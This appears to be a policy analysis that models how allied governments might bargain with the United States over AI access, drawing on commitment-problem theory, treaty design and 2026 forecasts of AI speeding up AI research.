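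Suppose that delivering a package takes half as much from the leader as the ally gains, and that each point the ally concedes is worth one point to the leader. If the lead comes, the early package takes 50 points from the leader when it keeps its promise, which it does with probability 0.6, so the average loss is 30. The late package takes 12 on average and brings in 15 in concessions, so a leader that waits can expect to gain 3 if the lead comes. To settle early, the leader must be compensated for both the loss of 30 and the forgone gain of 3. Because both depend on the lead coming, it will ask for at least 33 points multiplied by its own estimate of the chance that the lead comes.

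| Leader's estimate of the chance of a lead | Ally's estimate | Least the leader accepts | Most the ally pays |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 15.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 26.4 | 15.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 40.8 |

The two sides can make a deal if they both think a lead is unlikely or both think it is likely. They can't reach one in the third row, where the leader wants 26.4 points for a promise the ally values at 15.3 at most. Both may be bargaining honestly, but each will think the other unreasonable. In this example, a deal is possible only if the leader's estimate of the probability of a lead is no more than about 1.55 times the ally's.

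The last row shows the best case for an ally. If British officials expected a decisive American lead and officials in Washington doubted it, Britain could get protection for much less than it thought the protection was worth. An ally that takes AI seriously should therefore approach the leader before the leader's government comes to expect such a lead.

Even a confident leader may accept a smaller concession if it needs help urgently. Suppose each point that the ally concedes now is worth two points to the leader, because the race with China is close. The leader in the third row will then accept 13.2 points, and the ally is willing to concede that much.

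The two sides could also agree that the ally pays only if the leader gains a decisive lead. Any payment between 33 and 51 points would then suit both, whatever their estimates. But most of what allies can offer is useful to the leader only before it gains that lead. An ally could instead promise things that keep their value, such as land and electricity for data centres, and a leader with a decisive lead would have little trouble collecting them.

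### How far apart the forecasts are

Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, thinks that most allied governments greatly underestimate AI. He compares offering them AI access to travelling back to 2015 to sell shares in the chip company NVIDIA, when buyers would have paid far less than the shares would later be worth. So although the leader has more leverage than its customers, it can't get them to make large, lasting concessions for something they don't yet know they need.

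His main evidence is how governments reacted to the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on imports of advanced chips. The framework put India in the second tier, which threatened any Indian plan to build large data centres, and it split the European Union between tiers. Leicht saw no serious reaction at the top of any affected government except the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration scrapped the framework shortly before Leicht wrote, to make a deal with the Emirates. Allied governments may have become more alert since then, especially after Washington briefly rationed access to models in June 2026.

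Expectations about AI can differ widely within one country. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which employed or partnered with the researchers. Among the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, but only 5 per cent of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

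According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the research, the August 2026 surveys covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, who largely agreed about what AI could already do. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, which gave American growth in 2030 of 5.4 per cent for the median member of the public and 17.1 per cent for the median employee. In a second survey of the public in September, 44 per cent now expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The public survey used an opt-in online panel, and the analysis left out everyone who answered "don't know".

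These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities of a decisive lead, and neither group makes foreign policy. But 91% is about 2.3 times 39%, and if American and allied officials' estimates of the chance of such a lead differed by the same ratio, they could not make a deal in the example.

In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. So the two groups seem to disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about the consequences. If governments disagree in the same way, showing allied officials what the newest systems can do might reduce the disagreement more than arguing with them about geopolitics.

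The demonstration would have to come from someone the ally trusts. Leicht reports that visits by the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspect a sales pitch. He would rather have the American foreign policy and security establishment brief its allies. That would help, but the American government also has an interest in persuading them. An ally with its own testers could check the claims and keep its conclusions private. In the example, an ally that raises its estimate from 0.3 to 0.8 becomes willing to concede up to 40.8 points, and it would be unwise to reveal this to the leader.

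### States that have to estimate power shifts

*Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) drops the assumption, standard in models of preventive war, that both sides know how power will change. In its model, states have to estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and they keep updating these estimates. Bas and Schub find that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. They tested the model on power shifts and interstate wars, and the evidence supported it.

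Having to estimate its future strength can keep a state from attacking. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war has suddenly jumped from 40 to 70 per cent, and a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. If the state knows that its chance will fall back to 40 per cent next year, its loss of 30 points will exceed the 25-point threshold from Powell's condition, so a very patient state attacks while it can. But a state that has to estimate its future strength will probably think that some of the gain will last. If it averages the old and new figures, it expects a 55 per cent chance next year. The expected loss is then only 15 points, so it has no reason to attack.

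Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, also argue that states on average behave prudently when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. However, Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model of states' future power and found that a state is more likely to be attacked when its expected chance of winning a future war rises. Both results can be true, because expected shifts may make war more likely while sudden gains in power lead states to expect large shifts less often than the standard models assume.

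For allies, this research is reassuring about war but less so about bargaining. Signing an agreement locks in an ally's position, so whatever makes states slower to attack may also make allies slower to settle. An ally that judges the future from the past will expect decades of gradual change to continue. After a breakthrough, American officials may assume their new advantage will last and see no need to secure allied support while they have it. Neither side would feel any urgency, and power could shift without a quarrel or an agreement.

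### Holding out for better terms

Two governments that want an agreement may still spend years deciding on its terms. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states first choose between two deals, each of which suits one of them better, and then have to keep the deal they have chosen. While they are choosing, each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both go without the benefits of cooperation. The longer the deal will last, the more each state gains from getting the version it prefers, so the longer it is prepared to hold out.

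Suppose the better deal is worth x a year to the first state and the worse one y. The second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Going without a deal costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If they do not agree at once, the average time until they do is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, each state's cost of going without a deal is 5, and both discount the future at a rate r of 10 per cent a year. The average delay is then one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. If they were more patient, with r at 2 per cent, the average delay would be five years. If r stayed at 10 per cent but each state's cost were 10, the average delay would be six months.

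These figures describe the slowest outcome the model allows. In other outcomes, one state may give in immediately. Fearon also admits that real governments can often split the difference, which may shorten the delay. He did not test the theory systematically, because he saw no good way to measure how much leaders care about the future. But his examples fit it. Governments quickly agree to support a currency for a few weeks, while Russia and Japan have argued for decades about the Kuril Islands.

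In Fearon's model, the leader has several advantages. If neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal, the one that loses less holds out longer and is more likely to get its preferred terms. When many allies are negotiating, the leader can also threaten to settle with some and leave the others out. France and Germany did this to Britain in the 1980s, when they threatened to form their own free trade area during talks on the Single European Act. South Korea might accept poor terms quickly if it thought Japan was about to sign.

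A rising state can also use the talks to gain time. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, includes a model in which a declining state cannot tell deliberate stalling from unavoidable delay. The rising state can therefore pass off its stalling as ordinary delay until the power shift is complete. An American promise to return to the subject after the next election might be sincere, but an ally could lose a year before it knew whether it was.

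Quick agreement can be a bad sign. Fearon notes that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal that neither expects the other to keep, so they may sign something vague for political purposes. If Washington agrees within a week to "deepen cooperation on trusted AI", the ally probably hasn't obtained any commitment that Washington would mind breaking.

### Long agreements and short ones

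Brennan and Buchanan thought people would agree more easily on long-lasting rules, because nobody can predict whom a rule will favour in thirty years. Fearon expects a long-lasting deal to be harder to reach, because there is more to fight over. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the two sides can already guess who will benefit.

Suppose a clause gives 1 point a year to whichever side turns out to be stronger and takes 1 point a year from the other. A government that is certain to be the stronger side gains 2 points from the clause over two years and 30 over thirty, so it has good reason to hold out for a long agreement that includes it. A government with an even chance of being stronger gains nothing on average, however long the agreement lasts. With a 60 per cent chance, it gains an average of only 6 points over thirty years, which would rarely justify a long delay.

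An ally can consider the leader's uncertainty when it decides what to ask for. American officials can be fairly sure that the United States will own more AI computing power than Japan for many years, so a permanent Japanese share in American AI revenue would probably lead to a long dispute. They can be much less sure which country will make the scarcest robot parts in 2040, so a mutual promise not to cut off supplies at short notice could be fairly easy to agree on even if it lasted for decades. For access to models and prices, a two-year agreement would give both sides less to fight over than a longer one.

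Time pressure also discourages holding out, but only if both sides believe in it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, they let several deadlines pass. A close race with China could put similar pressure on Washington, since allied chipmaking equipment won't help win the race if it arrives after the race is over. If American officials think they have already won, an ally has no deadline to use, and holding out will mostly use up its own time.

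## How forecasts of a fast takeoff change the calculation

Two years of talks do little harm if the power shift is twenty years away, but great harm if it is eighteen months away. The forecasts with the earliest dates assume a *fast takeoff*, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. Most people who expect one think AI will take over the research that produces better AI. By late 2026 several leading companies had published figures on how much of that research their systems were already doing, so an ally can compare the forecasts with some evidence.

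### How AI could speed up AI research

An AI company improves its models by using more chips and finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If AI can find these algorithms, each discovery gives the company more or better AI researchers, which may make the next discovery sooner. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this software feedback loop from two wider ones. AI could also design better chips, and it could eventually run the whole process of building them.

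The software loop can speed up or fizzle out, depending on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest model, the supply of chips is fixed and the amount of AI research done each month is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes as long as the previous one multiplied by

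2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 1, the doublings come at regular intervals. If r is above 1 they come faster and faster, and if it is below 1 they slow down. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. The time for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, varies enormously:

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (r) | Time for ten doublings |
|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | about 13 years |
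| 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | about 19 months |
| 2 | about 10 months |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how much past research had improved algorithms and concluded that the feedback could well outrun diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a middle estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one at about 20 per cent. Their forecast starts when AI can fully replace human AI researchers, so an ally needs a separate forecast of when that will happen.

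The range for r covers every row of the table, from the top row, where an ally has time for several rounds of negotiation, to the bottom row, where it may have time for none.

The kind of feedback loop matters to allies as well as its speed. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and one that involves the whole chip production chain to spread it across many countries and industries. Dutch and Japanese suppliers are part of that chain, but they would have no role in a software loop that runs entirely on chips the United States already owns.

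### What could slow the feedback down

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. In the model, if the number of chips stays the same, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers who work nine times as fast find better algorithms three times as fast.

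Algorithms are also only one source of progress. Suppose they used to supply half of it, and a growing stock of chips the other half. The company has made its researchers nine times as fast, which triples the pace of discovery, but its models improve only twice as fast.

Diminishing returns reduce the gain further, because a company that works faster runs out of easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore argues that AI has to help more and more just to maintain a faster pace. By this reasoning, a company that has kept up a doubled pace for some months needs AI to make its researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra is very unsure of this number. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

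Better algorithms are also of little use until the company has trained a new model with them. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, had left this delay out of its model. Adding it for the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August lowered the forecast probability of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gave a 25 per cent chance that unforeseen steps would stretch the takeoff to at least six months.

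All these limits can loosen. AI with better judgement about which experiments to run would waste less chip time, and companies keep buying more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck so far that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence that acceleration won't halt early, but returns could diminish too gradually for anyone to notice for a year.

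### Forecasts that moved by a year in three months

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, the group's Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

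Meanwhile, their forecasts were moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

The August update includes a method simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of twenty. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

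Small changes to the inputs change the date a lot. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as corrected surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the wait is 15 months. If AI made programmers only 4 per cent faster in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is about three years and eight months.

In November, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work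 before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. The estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, with most in the second half of 2027. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods extrapolate data from a single company, Anthropic, and would all be wrong if those data were misleading. The group also published quickly because of the urgency, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

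### What the companies' own figures show

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

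The jump in Anthropic's models in late 2025 may have come from reinforcement learning rather than AI coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit a year later.

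If so, Anthropic has moved to a faster but steady pace, and there is no reason to expect a second doubling. If METR is right that AI caused the speed-up, each improvement in the models should help bring the next one forward. The measured speed-up is the same in both cases, and Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing it to AI from the public report, so an allied government cannot tell from that report which explanation is right.

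OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the company's agents more directly, using tasks that its researchers gave them. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they did well at monitoring training runs but had a 75 per cent failure rate on complex code for running models.

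In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) takes these data as evidence against the fast forecasts. He compared the length of task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80 per cent success rate, with the length that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 100. He also found that the gap was growing.

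Naam's comparison is a good reason not to infer AI's ability at real work directly from benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the speed of research, since an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent gets it right 46 per cent of the time, and checking takes 20 minutes. The researcher spends 20 minutes checking every task and another three hours redoing each one the agent got wrong. That averages just under two hours per task, which is about 1.5 times faster than working without the agent. If the agent were right 90 per cent of the time, the average would be 38 minutes and the work would be nearly five times faster, so most of the speed-up comes as the last failures disappear.

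Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November, The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown in those few weeks, or "major factor" may be a looser standard than a measured speed-up. The October report deserves more weight because it included figures.

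In autumn 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which shows how well the company's models predict text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Researchers call the prediction error the loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

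Again there is an ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. This would produce a steep drop and then a return to roughly the old pace.

Loss is also an uncertain guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. OpenAI's loss has also broken with its old trend, while two indexes of capability have stayed on theirs. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes METR's tentative explanation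 that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

There is therefore good evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it will compound. An ally should judge its leverage by what the fastest American company can do rather than by the average, because the United States needs only one company to find substitutes for allied goods.

### The slow forecasts and their record

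Forecasters outside the companies have given far later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens during the century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, expects it in 2047. The AI Futures Project thinks its own milestone for white-collar work, which is if anything harder to reach, may come twenty years earlier.

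The panel answered in April and May, before most of the evidence from inside the companies existed, so its members might give earlier dates now. But many of them have probably heard confident predictions of a technological revolution before, and they may doubt that success at AI research would carry over so quickly to every other profession.

People who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July. Todd was more bullish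 than most, yet he predicted a score of 32 per cent on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and models had reached 94 per cent by September.

Eighteen months of underestimates are a reason to bring the slow forecasts forward, but they don't show by how much. Revenue and mathematics scores are much easier to predict than the date when American factories can do without Japanese materials, and progress could still fall short of forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred for most of those 18 months.

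### Speed and the value of a promise

A fast takeoff reduces what the leader will offer later, which gives the ally a reason to settle early. But it may also make the leader less likely to honor an early deal, which would make settling early less valuable.

In the invented example, the speed of the shift first affects g, the value of the late package. If the shift is slow, the leader still needs its allies for a long time, and the late package might be worth 80, close to the early package's 100. Forethought gives a hopeful reason why the leader could still need allies even with very capable AI. AI creates economic value in combination with factories, skilled people and supplier relationships, most of which are outside the United States. If the shift is fast, the leader may need nothing from the ally by the time the ally is ready to sign, and g could be zero.

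If the leader keeps its promises with probability 0.6, an ally facing a slow shift should settle now only if it puts the chance of a decisive lead above 0.56. That threshold drops to 0.29 when g is 40 and to 0.25 when g is zero. So far, a faster shift makes settling more attractive, though most of the change comes before g falls to 40.

A fast shift can also lower h, the chance that the agreement is honoured. Slow change gives allied and American firms years to become dependent on each other, and gives the leader reason to protect its reputation among partners it will need again. In a fast takeoff, both restraints could disappear at once. A leader building its systems in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of them or get into a crisis with China.

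However, if the shift comes within eighteen months, the government that made the promise may still be in office when the time comes to keep it. An ally that trusts the current administration more than its possible successors might then think the promise more likely to be kept than if the shift took twenty years.

The next table combines both effects. Its last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that the leader irrevocably delivers 30 of the early package's 100 units before the shift. As before, the package has value only if the lead comes.

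| The shift | Late package (g) | Chance of being honoured (h) | Threshold for settling now | Threshold with 30 units delivered first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 80 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Moderate | 40 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Fast, promises as reliable as before | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Fast, promises weaker | 0 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fast, promises much weaker | 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
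| Fast, promises almost worthless | 0 | 0.1 | never | 0.41 |

The ally's trust matters more here than the collapse of the late terms. If a fast takeoff reduces h from 0.6 to below about 0.51, the ally has less reason to settle than it would in a moderate shift. At h = 0.2, it should settle only if at least 75 per cent sure of a decisive lead, and at h = 0.1 it should refuse even if certain of one.

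But if the ally receives 30 units early, it should settle at a probability of 0.34 even if it expects the leader to keep only one promise in five. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has good reason to negotiate urgently, but it should seek smaller benefits this year instead of larger ones promised for 2035.

The ally also has to choose things that keep their value. A copy of today's best model, running on chips in Osaka, would be useful for years if progress were slow, but in a fast takeoff it might be obsolete within a year. Repairs to the software that controls a power grid are a better choice because they fix existing vulnerabilities however fast AI advances, although stronger AI may find others. Money paid up front is also a good choice because it is hard to take back.

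A fast takeoff in software might not destroy an ally's leverage as quickly, because the United States would still need Dutch lithography machines until it had built replacements. In the example, that would keep g well above zero for a while. An ally should therefore ask forecasters how long physical industry would lag behind software, since that lag cannot be inferred from the headline dates for superhuman researchers.

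### Treaties and quick deals

South Korea and the United States announced free trade talks in February 2006 and signed an agreement in June 2007. They reopened parts of it in 2010, and it took effect only in March 2012. The two countries were allies and both wanted the deal, but it still took six years, which is not unusual for a treaty that legislatures have to approve.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes AI as moving "lightning fast" while most institutions, including governments, move slowly. An ally that accepted the AI Futures Project's dates and opened treaty talks today would probably still be negotiating when a superhuman AI researcher arrived.

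A government can often get a less formal arrangement much sooner, but a later American administration can drop it more easily. Suppose a treaty takes two years to conclude and has a 0.6 chance of being honoured, while an executive agreement takes three months and has a 0.4 chance. Suppose also that the lead is certain to come eventually, the early package is worth 100, and the ally gives up its 15 points only when it signs. If the lead comes before the ally signs, the talks collapse and the ally gets nothing.

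| Yearly chance that the lead arrives | Value of seeking the treaty | Value of the quick agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 41 | 25 |
| 20% | 29 | 24 |
| 40% | 16 | 22 |

The quick agreement is the better choice if the yearly chance of a power shift is above about 29 per cent. At 40 per cent, the ally would have only a 36 per cent chance of finishing the treaty in time, so the treaty's greater reliability would usually not matter. The ally could sign the quick agreement first and then seek a treaty, provided the first deal leaves the ally with something to offer.

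### Weighing forecasts that disagree

A minister who hears 2027 from one adviser and 2049 from another should work out what each choice would be worth under each forecast, then average those values according to how much weight each forecast deserves. Planning for the midpoint, 2038, would be a mistake. Neither adviser thinks that year is particularly likely, and the plan would come too late if the first is right and give up freedom of action early if the second is. Henry found the same mistake in planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average.

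Suppose that under the fast forecast the chance of a decisive lead during the life of the agreement is 60 per cent, the late package is worth nothing and h is 0.4. The 60 per cent figure has to allow for superhuman AI arriving without giving anyone a decisive lead. Under the slow forecast the chance is 20 per cent, the late package is worth 80 and h is 0.6.

If the fast forecast is right, settling is worth 0.6 × 40 − 15 = 9 and waiting is worth nothing. If the slow forecast is right, settling is worth −3 and waiting is worth 6.6, so settling is worse by 9.6. The ally should therefore settle if it gives the fast forecast a weight above about 52 per cent.

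The terms of the agreement can change that figure. If h is only 0.2 under the fast forecast, the ally should not settle in exchange for promises alone under either forecast. But if the leader also delivers 30 units in advance, settling is better than waiting by 11.4 under the fast forecast and worse by 7.2 under the slow one. Settling is then the better choice if the ally gives the fast forecast more than about 39 per cent of the weight.

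How far a government should revise a forecast after seeing new evidence depends on what else could explain that evidence. Suppose a government thought the fast forecast had a 20 per cent chance of being right before it read METR's report on Anthropic, and that the reported speed-up had a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the forecast was right and a 4 per cent chance if it was wrong. The government should then raise its estimate from 20 to 71 per cent.

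Suppose there was also a 30 per cent chance that the late gain from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist describes would produce the same figures, whichever forecast was right. The weight should then rise only to 31 per cent. The ally should settle under either version of the deal if the weight is 71 per cent, but wait under both if it is 31 per cent. The cause of the speed-up therefore matters more to its decision than whether the figure is 1.9 or 1.4.

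The two explanations will become easier to tell apart with time. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about the current rate through 2027, the one-time gain will look more likely. If the pace doubles again without a matching increase in chips or another new training method, the ally should give most weight to the fast forecast. Waiting for this evidence is risky, because if progress is compounding, the ally's terms may get worse before a second doubling is clear in the data.

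The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so one would also change the calculation. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Lorica notes that Anthropic worries companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by getting more out of reinforcement learning.

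A slowdown is politically uncertain. In September, Leicht and Singer reported that President Trump had shown no interest in one, that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time and that Beijing had rejected the idea. Some delay may happen anyway. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

A slowdown that lowered the yearly chance of a lead from 40 to 20 per cent would make the treaty a better choice than the quick agreement. But if the slowdown only delayed the takeoff by a year and the shift was just as abrupt, late terms would still be worthless and promises just as weak, though the ally would have another year to obtain delivery.

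## Agreements that can be revised and enforced as power shifts

An ally that cannot tell which forecast is right could sign a three-year agreement and renegotiate when it knows more. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of international agreements and found that the typical one has an end date. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements have one, as do just over half of the environmental ones. An ally could also tie some terms to AI progress, or ask for guarantees that would still work after it lost its leverage.

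### Why states write end dates into treaties

States often can't tell how an agreement will divide the gains until they have tried it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models two states choosing between one long agreement and two short ones with a renegotiation in between. Suppose they mean to share 100 points equally in each of two periods, but in practice one will get 80 and the other 20, and neither knows which. Under the long agreement, the lucky state ends up with 160 points and the unlucky one with 40. With two short agreements, if they restore the equal division after the first period, the totals are 130 and 70.

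The average is 100 either way, so a state that dislikes risk will prefer two short agreements, provided that renegotiating isn't too burdensome. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) therefore treats end dates as a kind of insurance.

This insurance is worth less when other events obscure the agreement's effects. If South Korea's chip exports rose after it signed an AI deal, its officials might not know whether the deal or a worldwide boom was the cause, and would then have learned little to use in the next round.

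The evidence fits the model. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About 60 per cent of them involved high uncertainty about either outside shocks or how the agreement would work, and these were more likely to have an end date. *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* similarly finds that governments tend to renegotiate investment treaties when they learn something new about the treaties' consequences.

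An end date can also make a promise more reliable. The United States signed four food-aid agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time, and the cooperation outlasted each agreement. Koremenos suggests that the United States has ratified some permanent human rights treaties partly because they are so vague that they require little. An ally might get more from a three-year promise of access to named models than from a vague, permanent "AI partnership".

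### When renegotiation favours the stronger side

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the states renegotiate because they have learned something, and their bargaining power stays the same. A declining ally can't assume that its power will stay the same. Suppose it and the leader divide 100 points in each of two periods. They split the first 100 equally, but by the second period the leader is strong enough to demand 80. Two short agreements would then give the ally 70 points in total, while a long agreement on equal terms would give it 100 if the leader kept it. Even if the ally would get nothing in the second period when the leader broke the agreement, the long agreement would be better for the ally on average as long as the leader had more than a 40 per cent chance of keeping it.

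Brazil was in this position in the coffee trade. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised and steadied prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted flexibility. They settled the dispute by giving the agreement an end date. Later negotiations reduced Brazil's share from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent by 1983. But Koremenos thinks the dispute would have been intractable without the end date, so Brazil's alternative may have been no agreement at all.

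A rising state has its own reason to prefer short agreements. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* points out that such a state expects to be able to demand more later, so it gives up an opportunity when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. An ally that wants a long agreement with high exit costs should therefore expect to offer more in return. Washington might propose a two-year deal because it is unsure how AI will develop, or because it is confident that it will be stronger by then.

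### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend part of an agreement. Nearly all trade agreements have one, because governments can't predict when an industry at home will demand protection. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, show that such clauses can make cooperation last longer, provided that governments have to give something up to use them. Under world trade rules, for instance, a country that uses the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation.

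An escape clause works only if the fee for using it is within a certain range. Suppose the leader loses 5 points by keeping an AI access agreement in an ordinary year and 30 in a crisis, when it wants all its chips for itself. Breaking the agreement for good would lose it 20 points of future cooperation. Without an escape clause, it would break the agreement in the first crisis. If it could suspend access for a fee of 10 points, it would pay the fee in a crisis and keep the agreement in other years. A fee below 5 would tempt it to suspend access every year, and one above 20 would be no better than having no clause.

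Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach because neither side is stuck with the initial terms forever. This partly answers Fearon's worry that states will hold out longer for better terms when a deal is meant to last.

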